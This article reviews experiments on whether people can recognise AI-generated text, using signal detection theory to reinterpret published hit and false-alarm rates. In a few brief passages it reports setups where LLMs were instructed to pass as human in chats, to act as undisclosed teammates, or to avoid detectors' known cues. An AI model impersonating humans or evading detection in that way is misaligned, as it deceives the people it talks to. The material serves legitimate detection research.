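# Can people learn to recognise AI-generated text?

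## What readers are asked to judge, and what counts as exposure

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. Their output now appears in news, product reviews, student essays and job applications, often without a label. Since about 2019, researchers have run experiments on whether readers can tell it from human writing and, less often, whether readers improve as they see more of it.

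The results disagree sharply. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviewers who suspect that a machine wrote the book they bought, cites several studies in which readers did little or no better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, readers were right 50–52% of the time about self-presentations (the profiles people write for job applications or dating sites). They were right 46.6% of the time about poems and, even after training, only about 55% of the time about text from GPT-3, a model from 2020. Newer work looks similar at first sight. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only 2 of 24 results on text were clearly above 50%. This was a strict test, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of readers, not the number of judgments.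 As a result, two admissions raters who were right 97% and 99% of the time are among the results not clearly above 50%.

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles to five people who often write with LLMs. The five received no training or feedback, yet their majority vote was wrong about just one article.

Differences between readers explain some of this gap, but the studies also differ in what they count as AI text, how they pose the question, and what kind of experience their readers had. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) call earlier experiments "incomparable in almost every aspect" in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, a preprint of the study later published as *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*.

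### What "AI-generated" covers

There is no agreed definition of AI-generated text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) compares several. One includes any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", so a student's own essay counts as AI text once a chatbot has proofread it. Another covers only coherent, relevant content that an LLM generated, which probably excludes the essay. Geng and Poibeau suspect that most tests sample only what LLMs write in response to the most common and direct prompts, a small part of what these models can write.

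In the simplest case, someone types a request and the LLM writes the whole text. The amount of human material in the request still varies. Russell and colleagues gave the LLM the title, subtitle, length and publication of a real article and let it write the rest. Milička and colleagues gave it the first 500 words of a human text and told it to continue in the same style, which presumably makes the output harder to recognise.

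LLM-edited text apparently differs from generated text in kind, not just in degree. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) measured about 45,000 human-written and generated texts and more than 273,000 human texts that an LLM had edited. Generated text had a much more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that word use was spread more evenly. Editing raised the variety only slightly and lowered the entropy. A simple classifier using 14 such measurements separated generated from human text with over 90% accuracy for seven of the eight LLMs, but did much worse at separating edited from human text. No readers took part, so this is only indirect evidence about people, but it gives a reason to doubt that someone who has learned to spot generated text will also spot editing.

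The amount of AI editing also varies. *MixDetect* (2026) multiplies how much of a text was edited by how heavy the editing was, so a light polish of every sentence can get the same score as a complete rewrite of one paragraph. A reader would have a solid block of machine prose to notice in the rewritten paragraph, but only faint traces in the polished text. Studies and detectors also differ on how much editing makes a text count as AI. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used datasets that count any LLM edit as AI prose, including one set of texts in which the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain threshold of editing, and Desai and colleagues declined to score it on those texts. The two rules can label the same document differently, so a human reader's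 answer could be right under one and wrong under the other.

Another question is whose ideas a text contains. In August 2026 Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI, and the editor of the opinion pages defended him, saying the opinion was genuinely his. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case and separates a text's ideas (its claims, events and organisation) from its prose. Either can come from a person or a machine, which makes four combinations.

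The combination of AI ideas and human prose looks odd but is easy to produce. Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer science students and faculty write 50 stories from outlines of LLM-written stories, without seeing the original stories. Someone who calls one of the results human is right only about the prose. Pangram, a detector that analyses prose, flagged 8% of them as AI, while a detector that the team had trained on outlines instead of wording flagged 68%.

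Most experiments with human readers use text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, and ask about the prose. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) is an exception. Both writers in each pair had access to an AI chatbot, and one had seen a warning about AI detection. Judges picked the warned writer's text as the human one in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons. This figure measures how often that text sounded more human to the judges, not how accurately they detected AI, since either writer could have used the chatbot.

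### Four ways to run the test

The most common format shows readers **one text at a time**. In each round of Russell and colleagues' experiment, annotators read 60 articles in random order, 30 of them AI-written, and labelled each one human or AI. Guessing gives 50% accuracy here, but only because half the articles were AI-written. If nine texts in ten were human, a reader who answered "human" every time would be right 90% of the time. It is therefore safer to look at both the hit rate (the share of AI texts that a reader calls AI) and the false-alarm rate (the share of human texts that a reader calls AI). The two rates are equal for someone who is guessing. Four annotators in the same study who did not use LLMs for writing had a hit rate of 56.7% and a false-alarm rate of about 52%, so they were close to guessing.

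In some single-text studies, readers rate each text on a scale, so there is no percentage correct to report. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 ratings of news texts from 1,054 people and compared the average ratings of machine and human text. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

In a **forced choice**, the reader sees one human and one AI text and says which is which. Milička and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, on matching topics, and asked which one a human had written. Chance is again 50%, but scores above it are not directly comparable with scores on single texts. The reader can compare the two texts, and a general habit of suspecting AI does not lower the score, because exactly one of them is AI. By the standard theory of such tests, an unbiased reader with a sensitivity (d′, a measure of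 how well someone tells the two kinds apart) of 1 should get 69% right on single texts and 76% on pairs.

In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) used both formats on the same people, who scored 57% on single texts and 78% on pairs. The texts also differed, since the single items were short texts on general and scientific topics and the pairs were social media comments. By the same theory, people who score 57% on single texts should score only about 60% on pairs. Most of the gap probably comes from the comments being easier, or from some benefit of comparison that the theory leaves out.

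The wording of a forced choice affects how well people do, even though "Which one is the AI?" and "Which one is the human?" are logically the same question when there are two texts. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked both questions in a study where people compared short human and GPT-5 answers to questions about a story. Sensitivity was 0.77 when people looked for the AI and 0.27 when they looked for the human.

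The third format asks readers to **find the point where a human text turns into AI text**. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) made this into a game, using LLMs that are now very old, mainly GPT-2. Players saw a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. The first sentence was always human, and players stopped at the sentence where they thought the AI text began. They found the exact place 23.4% of the time. Chance in this game is 10%, rather than the 50% of a coin flip, so they did more than twice as well as guessing.

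A looser way of scoring the same game gives a much higher score. In rounds that contained any machine text, players stopped on a machine-written sentence 72.3% of the time. But a player who always waited for the last sentence would score 100% on that measure.

**Live conversation** is the oldest of the four ideas and dates from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a recent version. A participant chats with a person and an LLM at the same time on a split screen for five minutes (fifteen in a replication), then picks the human. Results are usually given as how often the machine passes as the human. GPT-4.5 passed 73% of the time, so participants were right 27% of the time. Guessing would have made them right about 50% of the time, so they noticed some real difference between the two partners but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The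 result depended on instructing GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character. Without that instruction, it passed 36% of the time and participants were right 64% of the time.

A judge in a live chat can ask questions, which a reader of a finished article cannot do. The set-up can also change what score counts as chance. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put several people and several LLMs into group chats, where people recognised the machines fairly accurately. In such a chat, someone who gives the same answer about everybody gets a score that depends on how many machines are present. Accuracy also depends on whether judges know that they might be dealing with a machine. In one small chat experiment in Ramos's review, with 21 participants, accuracy was 85% among people who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% among those who did not.

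### Four kinds of exposure

Most everyday contact with AI text resembles the second of those conditions. People read it unknowingly, in a feed or a product review, and are not told afterwards which texts a machine wrote. Chein and colleagues set out two opposite predictions: heavy users of digital media might learn to tell the difference, or they might get so used to machine prose that it stops standing out. People who used smartphones and social media more were more likely to mistake AI texts for human ones, but their usage had no reliable link to their overall ability to tell the two apart. This is weak evidence, because the analysis was exploratory and phone habits are a poor measure of how much AI text someone has read, but it does not suggest that people improve through exposure alone.

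**Writing with an LLM** is different because the user knows where the text came from. Someone who edits chatbot drafts every day sees the same words and sentence structures recur and often has to remove them. The five accurate readers in Russell and colleagues' study had this kind of experience. Survey questions are often vaguer. Milička and colleagues asked how often participants worked with AI, and the answers did not predict accuracy. These two findings may be compatible, since the annotators near chance in Russell and colleagues' study included people who used LLMs for things other than writing. Perhaps the kind of use matters and not the frequency, but with only nine annotators that is a guess. In Zhao and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answer but no better at identifying the human's.

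**Instruction** gives the reader someone else's list of cues, the features of a text that suggest whether a person or a model wrote it. This is much quicker than learning from months of editing drafts. But the reader also learns the list's mistakes, and a cue that works on one model's text may fail on the next model's, or on text that was edited rather than generated.

**Feedback** means telling readers after each judgment whether they were right. It is the only one of the four that directly tests a reader's idea of what AI text looks like, so someone with a wrong idea has a chance to drop it. In Milička and colleagues' experiment, readers who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. The group without feedback showed no measurable improvement over its 17 scored pairs.

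Studies often mix these kinds of exposure, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. Dugan and colleagues' game revealed the true author of every sentence at the end of a round, so all the players got feedback. One group of students also received a detailed guide to spotting machine text, and course credit that depended on their score. That group improved over time and the other did not, so feedback alone was evidently not enough for these players. But because the students received both the guide and the credit, we can't tell from this experiment which of them caused the improvement.

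## Separating the ability to tell from the tendency to say AI

When readers catch more AI texts, they may have become better at telling AI text from human text, or they may simply be answering "AI" more often. Either change raises the hit rate. For example, someone who suspects every tidy paragraph after reading a worrying article about chatbots in schools will catch more AI text, but will also wrongly accuse more people who wrote their own.

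Accuracy mixes the two together. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the limits of the senses, gives a separate number for each.

### A scale and a cut-off

Suppose a reader's impression of how AI-like a text is can be expressed as a score. AI texts score higher on average, but a dull press release by a person may well score higher than a lively story by an LLM. Plotting how often each score occurs gives two overlapping bell curves, one for human texts and one for AI texts. The reader picks a cut-off and answers "AI" for every text that scores above it. The hit rate is the share of AI texts above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts above it.

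Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why the hit rate is not enough. It falls when the two curves move closer together, but also when the reader adopts a stricter cut-off. The false-alarm rate separates these cases because it rises in the first case and falls in the second. However, if a reader never accuses a human writer, the false-alarm rate cannot fall, and a stricter cut-off looks the same as a loss of ability.

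To turn the two rates into distances on the scale, the theory uses a function called z. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the reader's cut-off. If c is positive, the reader needs more evidence than the midpoint represents before answering "AI", and so leans toward "human".

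Suppose readers are guessing, and call half of the AI texts and half of the human texts AI. After a warning that machine-written text is everywhere, they call 70% of both kinds AI. They now catch 20 more AI texts in every hundred, but d′ is still 0, because z(70%) is 0.52 and 0.52 − 0.52 = 0. Only c has changed, from 0 to −0.52. If half of the texts are AI, accuracy stays at 50%. If nine in ten are AI, accuracy rises from 50% to 66%, even though the readers are no better at telling AI text from human text.

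In a forced choice the reader doesn't need a cut-off, and can just pick whichever text seems more AI-like. The difference between two scores has a spread √2 times that of a single score, which leads to:

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

In Milička and colleagues' study, for example, scores of 65.1% with feedback and 55.4% without it convert to d′ values of 0.55 and 0.19. Accuracy on single texts can't be converted this way because it also depends on where readers set their cut-off for calling a text AI.

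A reader can still be biased in a forced choice, but only toward one of the two positions. The c that Zhao and colleagues report therefore measures a tendency to pick the first or the second answer, not suspicion of AI. The people who judged GPT-4's answers in their study showed no reliable preference for either position.

The value of z is infinite for rates of 0% and 100%, which are common when a reader sees only a few dozen texts. To keep z finite, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about scoring how well people check AI-assisted work, uses the log-linear correction. This adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of AI texts, and does the same for false alarms and human texts. A reader who catches 30 out of 30 AI texts then has a hit rate of 30.5/31, or 98.4%. A perfect score on 30 AI and 30 human texts gives a d′ of about 4.3.

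Another common correction changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of texts of that kind. *Meditation expertise influences response bias and prestimulus alpha activity*, an experiment on detecting faint touches, uses this correction. The choice of correction hardly matters with 30 texts of each kind, but with two of each, a reader who classifies every text correctly gets a d′ of 1.9 under the log-linear rule and 1.3 under this one. Anyone comparing d′ across very short tests should therefore check which correction each test used.

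### Published rates, converted

Most studies of AI text report percentages, which are easy to convert to d′ and c if the study gives separate figures for AI and human texts. In *DEDICAITE*, university teachers correctly identified 58% of AI texts and 72% of human texts. The hit rate is 58% and the false-alarm rate is 100% − 72% = 28%. Since z(58%) is 0.20 and z(28%) is −0.58, d′ is 0.20 + 0.58 = 0.78, and c is −½ (0.20 − 0.58) = +0.19. These teachers had some real ability to tell the texts apart and leaned slightly toward answering "human".

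In Russell and colleagues' study, the four annotators who did not write with LLMs labelled 56.7% of the AI articles and 52.5% of the human articles as AI, which gives a d′ of 0.17 − 0.06 = 0.11. With only 30 articles of each kind, one reader who guesses could easily score anywhere between −0.6 and +0.6 by luck, so 0.11 is not evidence of any ability, even for four people together. The five who often wrote with LLMs labelled 92.7% of the same AI articles and 3.3% of the same human articles as AI, for a d′ of 1.45 + 1.84 = 3.29.

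These rates come from the paper's main text. A table in the paper has slightly different false-alarm rates, 51.7% for the nonexperts and 4.0% for the experts. The experts' individual rates average 3.3%, which supports the main text. Using the table's figures would only change the two values of d′ to 0.13 and 3.20.

Converting recognition rates to d′ and c sometimes changes how a result should be interpreted. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers recognised 154 of 160 human answers and 112 of 160 chatbot answers. The paper concludes that they were particularly good at identifying human writing. (It calls the share of human answers they recognised "sensitivity", which is not the same as d′.) But readers can also score high on human texts by being reluctant to answer "AI". The two rates give a d′ of 2.30 and a c of +0.63, so these readers could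 tell the answers apart well but also leaned clearly toward answering "human". With the same d′ and no lean, they would have been right about 88% of the time on both kinds of answer.

People can lean the same way in live conversation even when they are barely able to tell AI from humans. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work on tasks by text chat in groups of three. In some groups, one or both of a person's teammates were undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, the participants labelled each teammate human, AI or "not sure". They labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human teammates as AI.

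| Study | Who judged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DEDICAITE* | University teachers | 58% | 28% | 0.78 | +0.19 |
| Russell and colleagues | Nonexperts | 56.7% | 52.5% | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| Russell and colleagues | Experts | 92.7% | 3.3% | 3.29 | +0.19 |
| *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* | Readers of medical answers | 70% | 3.8% | 2.30 | +0.63 |
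| Yan and colleagues | Chat teammates | 31.7% | 27.6% | 0.12 | +0.54 |

Sensitivity depends on the texts as much as on the reader, so the d′ column is not a ranking of people. Chatbot answers about eye disease may be easier to spot than a teammate's chat messages. Only two rows, Russell and colleagues' experts and nonexperts, share the same texts.

### When d′ is below zero

In some studies people do worse than guessing, which a bias toward answering "human" can't explain. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of language models as judges of authorship, explains that a bias moves the cut-off for all texts alike. It can lower the hit rate almost to zero, but it lowers the false-alarm rate too. The hit rate can fall below the false-alarm rate only if human texts seem more AI-like than AI texts do, which means the judge is detecting a real difference but interpreting it backwards.

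In the split-screen chats with GPT-4.5, for example, participants were correct 27% of the time, which converts to a d′ of √2 × (−0.61) = −0.87. Reversing every answer would have given a d′ of +0.87, which is higher than the university teachers in *DEDICAITE* scored on essays.

The cause is easier to see in Zhao and colleagues' study. They also used GPT-4 as a judge, and asked it to choose between a person's answer and one written by GPT-4, which tended to be longer. The judge favoured the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the human, so its d′ was 0.79 on the first task and −1.11 on the second. It also tended to pick whichever answer came first, but the order varied, so this can't explain the negative score.

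A small negative d′ usually needs no special explanation, because guessing can produce it. In Yan and colleagues' groups with one supportive AI teammate, d′ was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.21, which includes the zero expected from guessing.

### What a single d′ can hide

A group's d′ can be near zero even when some of its members are very good. Suppose nine readers out of ten are guessing and the tenth has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is a d′ of 3.3. The group's average rates are 54.5% and 45.5%, which give a d′ of 0.23. Most people would report this as "slightly above chance" and miss the reader who is right 95% of the time.

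Pooling also underestimates ability when readers are equally able but some are more suspicious than others. Suppose two readers both have a d′ of 2, but one leans strongly toward "AI" (c = −1) and the other strongly toward "human" (c = +1). On average, they label 74% of AI texts and 26% of human texts "AI", which gives a d′ of only 1.3. It is therefore better to compute d′ for each reader before averaging, if each has judged enough texts.

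Yan and colleagues computed d′ for each participant. The values averaged −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.70, and did not correlate reliably with AI literacy. They conclude that participants were uniformly poor at telling AI from human teammates, with no able minority. Individual scores from this experiment can't support that conclusion, because each person judged only two teammates. In a group with one AI, a participant judged one AI and one human, and after the log-linear correction the only possible scores are +1.35, 0 and −1.35. A guesser who answers "AI" half the time gets the top score one time in four. Participants in the other groups met teammates of only one kind, so either their hit rate or their false-alarm rate had no data behind it. The group-level d′ of 0.12, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.26, is much better supported than the claim about individuals.

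Russell and colleagues' annotators each judged 60 articles per round, enough to assess them individually. On the first set, where GPT-4o wrote the AI articles, the five experts' d′ values range from about 2.5 to 3.8 after correction. Annotator 3 had the lowest value and later did much worse on articles by o1-Pro, another OpenAI model, identifying only 5 of the 30 as AI. That hit rate of 17% looks far worse than guessing, but Annotator 3 never called a human-written article AI, so d′ was still about 1.2, with a c of +1.5.

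Annotator 3's c had been only +0.2 on the GPT-4o articles. The increase doesn't have to mean that this reader had become more trusting. The criterion is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and when AI text becomes more human-like, its curve moves toward the human one, which shifts the midpoint too. A reader who keeps the same standard then gets a higher c. In the final round, where o1-Pro had instructions to avoid the experts' known cues, Annotator 3 labelled none of the 30 AI articles and one of the 30 human articles as AI. The corrected d′ is −0.5, but it depends on a single article, which is too little evidence to conclude that this reader had the cues backwards.

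All of these formulas also assume that the two curves are equally wide. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies them to language models' decisions about when to act, therefore calls them equal-variance estimators. The assumption may not hold for AI text, because a hundred texts from one LLM and one prompt may vary less than texts by a hundred people.

Suppose that human texts have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI texts have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A reader with a cut-off at 0 has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, so d′ is 1. If the same reader becomes more cautious and moves the cut-off to 1, both rates are 16% and d′ is 0. At a cut-off of 1.5, the rates are 2% and 7%, and d′ is −0.5. The texts and the reader's perception of them haven't changed, but d′ has fallen from 1 to −0.5 because the cut-off moved. So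 the argument that bias can't produce a negative d′ is reliable only when the spreads are equal or the measure doesn't depend on a cut-off.

Laubrock uses a measure of that kind, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Judges rate how likely each text is to be AI, instead of only answering yes or no, and the AUC is how often a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. It corresponds to the proportion correct in a forced choice, so the formula is the same: d′ = √2 · z(AUC). In the example above it gives 0.63 wherever the reader puts the cut-off.

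On a set of short German chat messages, Laubrock reports an AUC of 0.82 for human participants, equivalent to a d′ of 1.29. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written some of the AI messages, labelled at most 16% of them AI when it had to pick a label, but its confidence ratings gave an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. The low rate of AI labels was mostly due to an extreme tendency to answer "human", though the labels alone would have suggested that the model couldn't recognise AI text.

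### Which way readers lean, and what moves them

Four of the five rows in the table have a positive c, meaning that people leaned toward answering "human". Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured this lean directly in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*. They showed 785 people news and social media posts made of text, pictures or both, and asked how likely each was to be AI-generated. These people also leaned toward "human", especially for social media posts.

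Sensitivity (d′) in that study was 2.83 for social media posts with both text and pictures, and 0.87 for those with text alone. Shen and colleagues describe the overall average of 1.64 as slightly better than guessing, but this understates it, since an unbiased reader with that d′ would be right 79% of the time. Much of this ability probably had little to do with prose, however. A mismatch between the picture and the text was among the main reasons people gave for suspecting AI.

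Yan and colleagues also describe their participants as having only a slight tendency to say "human", although the table gives them a c of +0.54. The difference arises because they report another measure, β, which is how common texts right at the reader's cut-off are among AI texts, divided by how common they are among human texts. A β of 1 means no bias, and theirs was 1.065. But the logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d′, so when d′ is almost zero, β stays close to 1 however strongly people lean toward one answer. The "not sure" answers also raise c, because the rates in the table count them as not calling the teammate AI. Leaving them out gives a c of about +0.37, which is still more than slight.

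A lean toward "human" isn't necessarily an error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best cut-off, which for AI text becomes:

β* = [P(human) / P(AI)] × [(value of a correct "human" + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If half of the texts are AI and both kinds of error are equally bad, β* is 1 and the reader should not favour either answer. If only 20% are AI, β* is 4. For a reader with a d′ of 1, the best c is then +1.39, which gives a hit rate of 19% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. This reader misses about four out of five AI texts, but no other c would get more answers right on average. A reader with a d′ of 3.3 should lean much less towards "human", with a c of +0.42, because good evidence can outweigh a low base rate.

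It is less clear whether readers adjust like this when told the base rate. Laubrock told language models in the prompt that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI. Models with only the initial training on text adjusted too little, and most of the models trained further as assistants adjusted too much. These results are weak evidence about people. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment in which people checked photo IDs, the share of fakes changed their criterion but had no detectable effect on d′. Readers of AI text might well behave similarly, but detecting a fake ID is a different task, and the people checking IDs experienced the base rate rather than being told it.

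There is better evidence that a warning changes people's answers. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same student paper with a made-up report from an AI detector. When the report had no highlighted sentences, raising its stated AI content from 7% to 87% raised teachers' average rating of the likelihood of AI involvement from 2.23 to 5.93 and lowered the average mark from 73 to 61 out of 100. Highlighting four formulaic sentences in red raised suspicion further at both percentages.

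Every teacher read the same words, so the text can't explain the difference. A single text isn't enough to compute d′, but the made-up percentage could not have helped anyone tell AI from human writing. A report from a working detector, however, would give the reader some real evidence, so it could raise d′ as well as shift the cut-off.

Exposure could shift the cut-off too. Chein and colleagues found that heavy smartphone users mistook more AI texts for human ones but were not reliably worse overall. A higher c with an unchanged d′ would produce roughly this pattern. An experiment that counted only how many AI texts they identified would have made them look less able to tell the two apart.

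The opposite worry is that training teaches people to label too much as AI. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) examines this for images. The training session contained 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so the analysts might simply have learned to expect more fakes. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while c moved toward "AI" by 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Most of their improvement therefore came from getting better at telling real images from generated ones.

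## How well untrained readers do

We need to know how well people do without lessons or corrections to judge whether training or experience helps them spot AI text. Untrained readers still have some experience, since most have probably read plenty of AI text without knowing it, and many use chatbots.

Researchers often describe such readers as "near chance", which covers too wide a range to be useful. Suppose half of the texts are AI and a reader doesn't lean toward either answer. The hit rate then equals the accuracy, p, and the false-alarm rate equals 1 − p, so

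d′ = z(p) − z(1 − p) = 2 · z(p)

An accuracy of 52% gives a d′ of 0.10, and 59% gives 0.46. Both accuracies could be called "near chance", though the second d′ is more than four times the first. Favouring one answer lowers accuracy, so the formula gives a minimum d′ for readers who do this.

### Early results

Köbis and Mossink (2021) found that people could not tell an LLM's poems from human ones when someone had first picked out the LLM's best work, but could when its poems were chosen at random. In the later poem experiments described above, readers did slightly worse than guessing.

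*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports the experiments on self-presentations mentioned earlier. Readers were right about room-rental hosts' profiles 52.2% of the time. They were right about dating profiles 51.6% of the time when paid for correct answers, and about professional profiles 51.2% of the time when given immediate feedback. Average accuracy in the main experiments was 51.7%, a d′ of about 0.09. No demographic group did better than the others.

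However, these readers agreed with each other slightly more often than they would have by guessing at random (Fleiss' kappa was 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They evidently shared some ideas about what AI text looks like, but those ideas mostly didn't help them identify it.

### Recent studies of written text

*TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) gives perhaps the best single estimate for ordinary readers, because it covers so many kinds of text. In the study, 214 people judged 500 texts in ten genres, half written by humans and half by LLMs. After quality screening, 7,943 judgments remained, or about 37 per person. People were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly toward answering "human", which gives a d′ of 0.46 or a little more, a real but small ability to tell the two apart. Two automatic detectors were right 88% of the time,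 so the texts contained a lot of evidence that readers missed.

People have done better on some narrower kinds of text. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and judged whether a person or an LLM had written each one. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024), people were right 76% of the time about text that an AI had written for an online study.

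The news study *Can Humans Tell?* seems to contradict this. It concludes that people cannot tell machine-written news from human-written news, since the average ratings of the two were almost identical. It also found no reliable difference between six LLMs, which ranged from GPT-4o to models small enough to run on a laptop.

But this was a weak test of whether people can tell AI from human text. About 98% of the news fragments were machine-written, because the researchers mainly wanted to compare the LLMs with each other. If the judgments split the same way, only about 46 of the 2,318 were about human text. The margin of error on the difference would then be roughly ±0.29 standard deviations, so the true d′ could still be 0.3.

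The judgments may not have split that way. The published test statistic fits a much more even split, so participants may have seen human fragments more often than their share of the pool would predict. The paper also says each participant rated at least five fragments, but that can't be right as stated, because 1,054 people would then have produced more than 5,000 judgments.

Pooling the ratings may also have hidden some ability. The participants fell into two groups, "Skeptics", who gave low ratings to everything, and "Believers", who gave high ones. Combining the groups widens the spread of ratings, which shrinks any difference measured in standard deviations. Nearly all the texts were machine-written, so someone who suspected everything would be right nearly every time. This casts doubt on another finding, that people who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate.

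*Bot or not*, a 2026 study of short stories co-authored by the psychologist Deena Weisberg of Villanova University, included two experiments with 905 adults in total. Each person read two stories on the same theme, one by a human and one by ChatGPT, and tried to pick the human one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on average. Accuracy was roughly 40% in one experiment and 52% in the other, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Some press coverage, such as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), mentioned only the lower figure.

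The study's abstract describes the participants as no better than chance. That is true of both experiments, but 40% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. If the 905 people split about evenly between the experiments, the margin of error is around 4.5 points, so these readers did reliably worse than chance. Their d′ was about −0.36, which means they noticed some difference between the stories but misinterpreted it.

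Another experiment in the same study suggests a reason. People rated the AI stories higher for quality, but they also rated any story higher if they believed a person had written it. Someone who expects the human story to be better will then often choose the AI's. This doesn't explain the other experiment's 52% result, though.

The choice of stories might have affected the scores. The experiment on quality used only three stories of each kind. If the other two experiments used similarly few, one unusually good or bad story could have moved the score by several points, no matter how many people read it.

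### Live conversation

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had each participant chat for five minutes with either a person or a program and then judge which it was. GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time, and real people 67% of the time. Participants therefore identified GPT-4 as a program 46% of the time (the hit rate) and mistook people for programs 33% of the time (the false-alarm rate), which gives a d′ of 0.34 and a c of +0.27. Contrary to the paper's title, they had a slight ability to tell the two apart, though a bias toward answering "human" hid some of it.

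The same experiment included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords and gives stock replies. It passed as human 22% of the time, for a d′ of 1.21. Since even a program this crude can pass that often, a pass rate on its own is a poor guide to how human-like a machine is.

Yan and colleagues' experiment with undisclosed AI teammates was a harder test, because nobody had told the participants to watch for AI. Sensitivity was 0.22 for creative writing, 0.15 for ranking items for survival and −0.02 for ethical dilemmas, but these differences are well within the margins of error.

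Participants also rated how human each teammate seemed. AI teammates averaged 5.10 and human ones 5.40, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand experiments. The standardised difference is about 0.18, close to the overall d′ of 0.12 from the labels. So participants did perceive some difference, although the choice between "AI", "human" and "not sure" was too coarse to show it clearly. Some of the difference may have been annoyance, since about half of the AI teammates had instructions to be contrarian.

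### What the reviews can support

Two systematic reviews conclude that people can't reliably tell AI content from human content, but neither shows that people have no ability at all.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, covering audio, images, video and text. Its preprint was titled *As good as chance*. For text, the average accuracy across 15 results was 52.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37.4% to 65.9%. This interval includes both 50% and the 59% that Kalashnikova and colleagues found. For readers who don't favour either answer, it corresponds to a d′ from −0.64 to +0.82, so the average reader could be guessing or could have moderate ability.

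Diel and colleagues also state that people detect a deepfake only 39% of the time, which they call worse than chance. This figure covers all four media and appears to be a hit rate. Combined with the overall accuracy of 55.5%, it would imply a false-alarm rate of about 28% and a d′ of about 0.3. These estimates are rough because the two averages come from partly different sets of results. Still, the low hit rate seems to reflect too much trust more than an inability to see any difference.

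A result that isn't statistically significant only means that guessing could have produced it. If readers were right 55% of the time in a forced choice, an experiment with 100 judgments would usually fail to detect their ability, and it would take nearly 800 judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To show that readers have no ability worth mentioning, a study needs a narrow confidence interval, close to zero, for their advantage over guessing. Jakesch and colleagues had thousands of readers and came close to showing this for self-presentations, but most studies are far too small to do so.

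This matters a lot for Ramos's count of only 2 text results in 24 clearly above 50%. Most of the studies gave no separate score for each reader, which is why the review based its margins of error on the number of readers. With the type of interval in the review (a Wilson interval), a result then counts as above chance only if the accuracy in percent is higher than

50 + 98 / √(number of readers)

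The threshold is 59.8% with 100 readers, 71.9% with 20, and above 100% with three or fewer, which no score can reach. Twelve of the 21 text studies in the review had 21 readers or fewer, so they needed a score of at least 71% to meet it.

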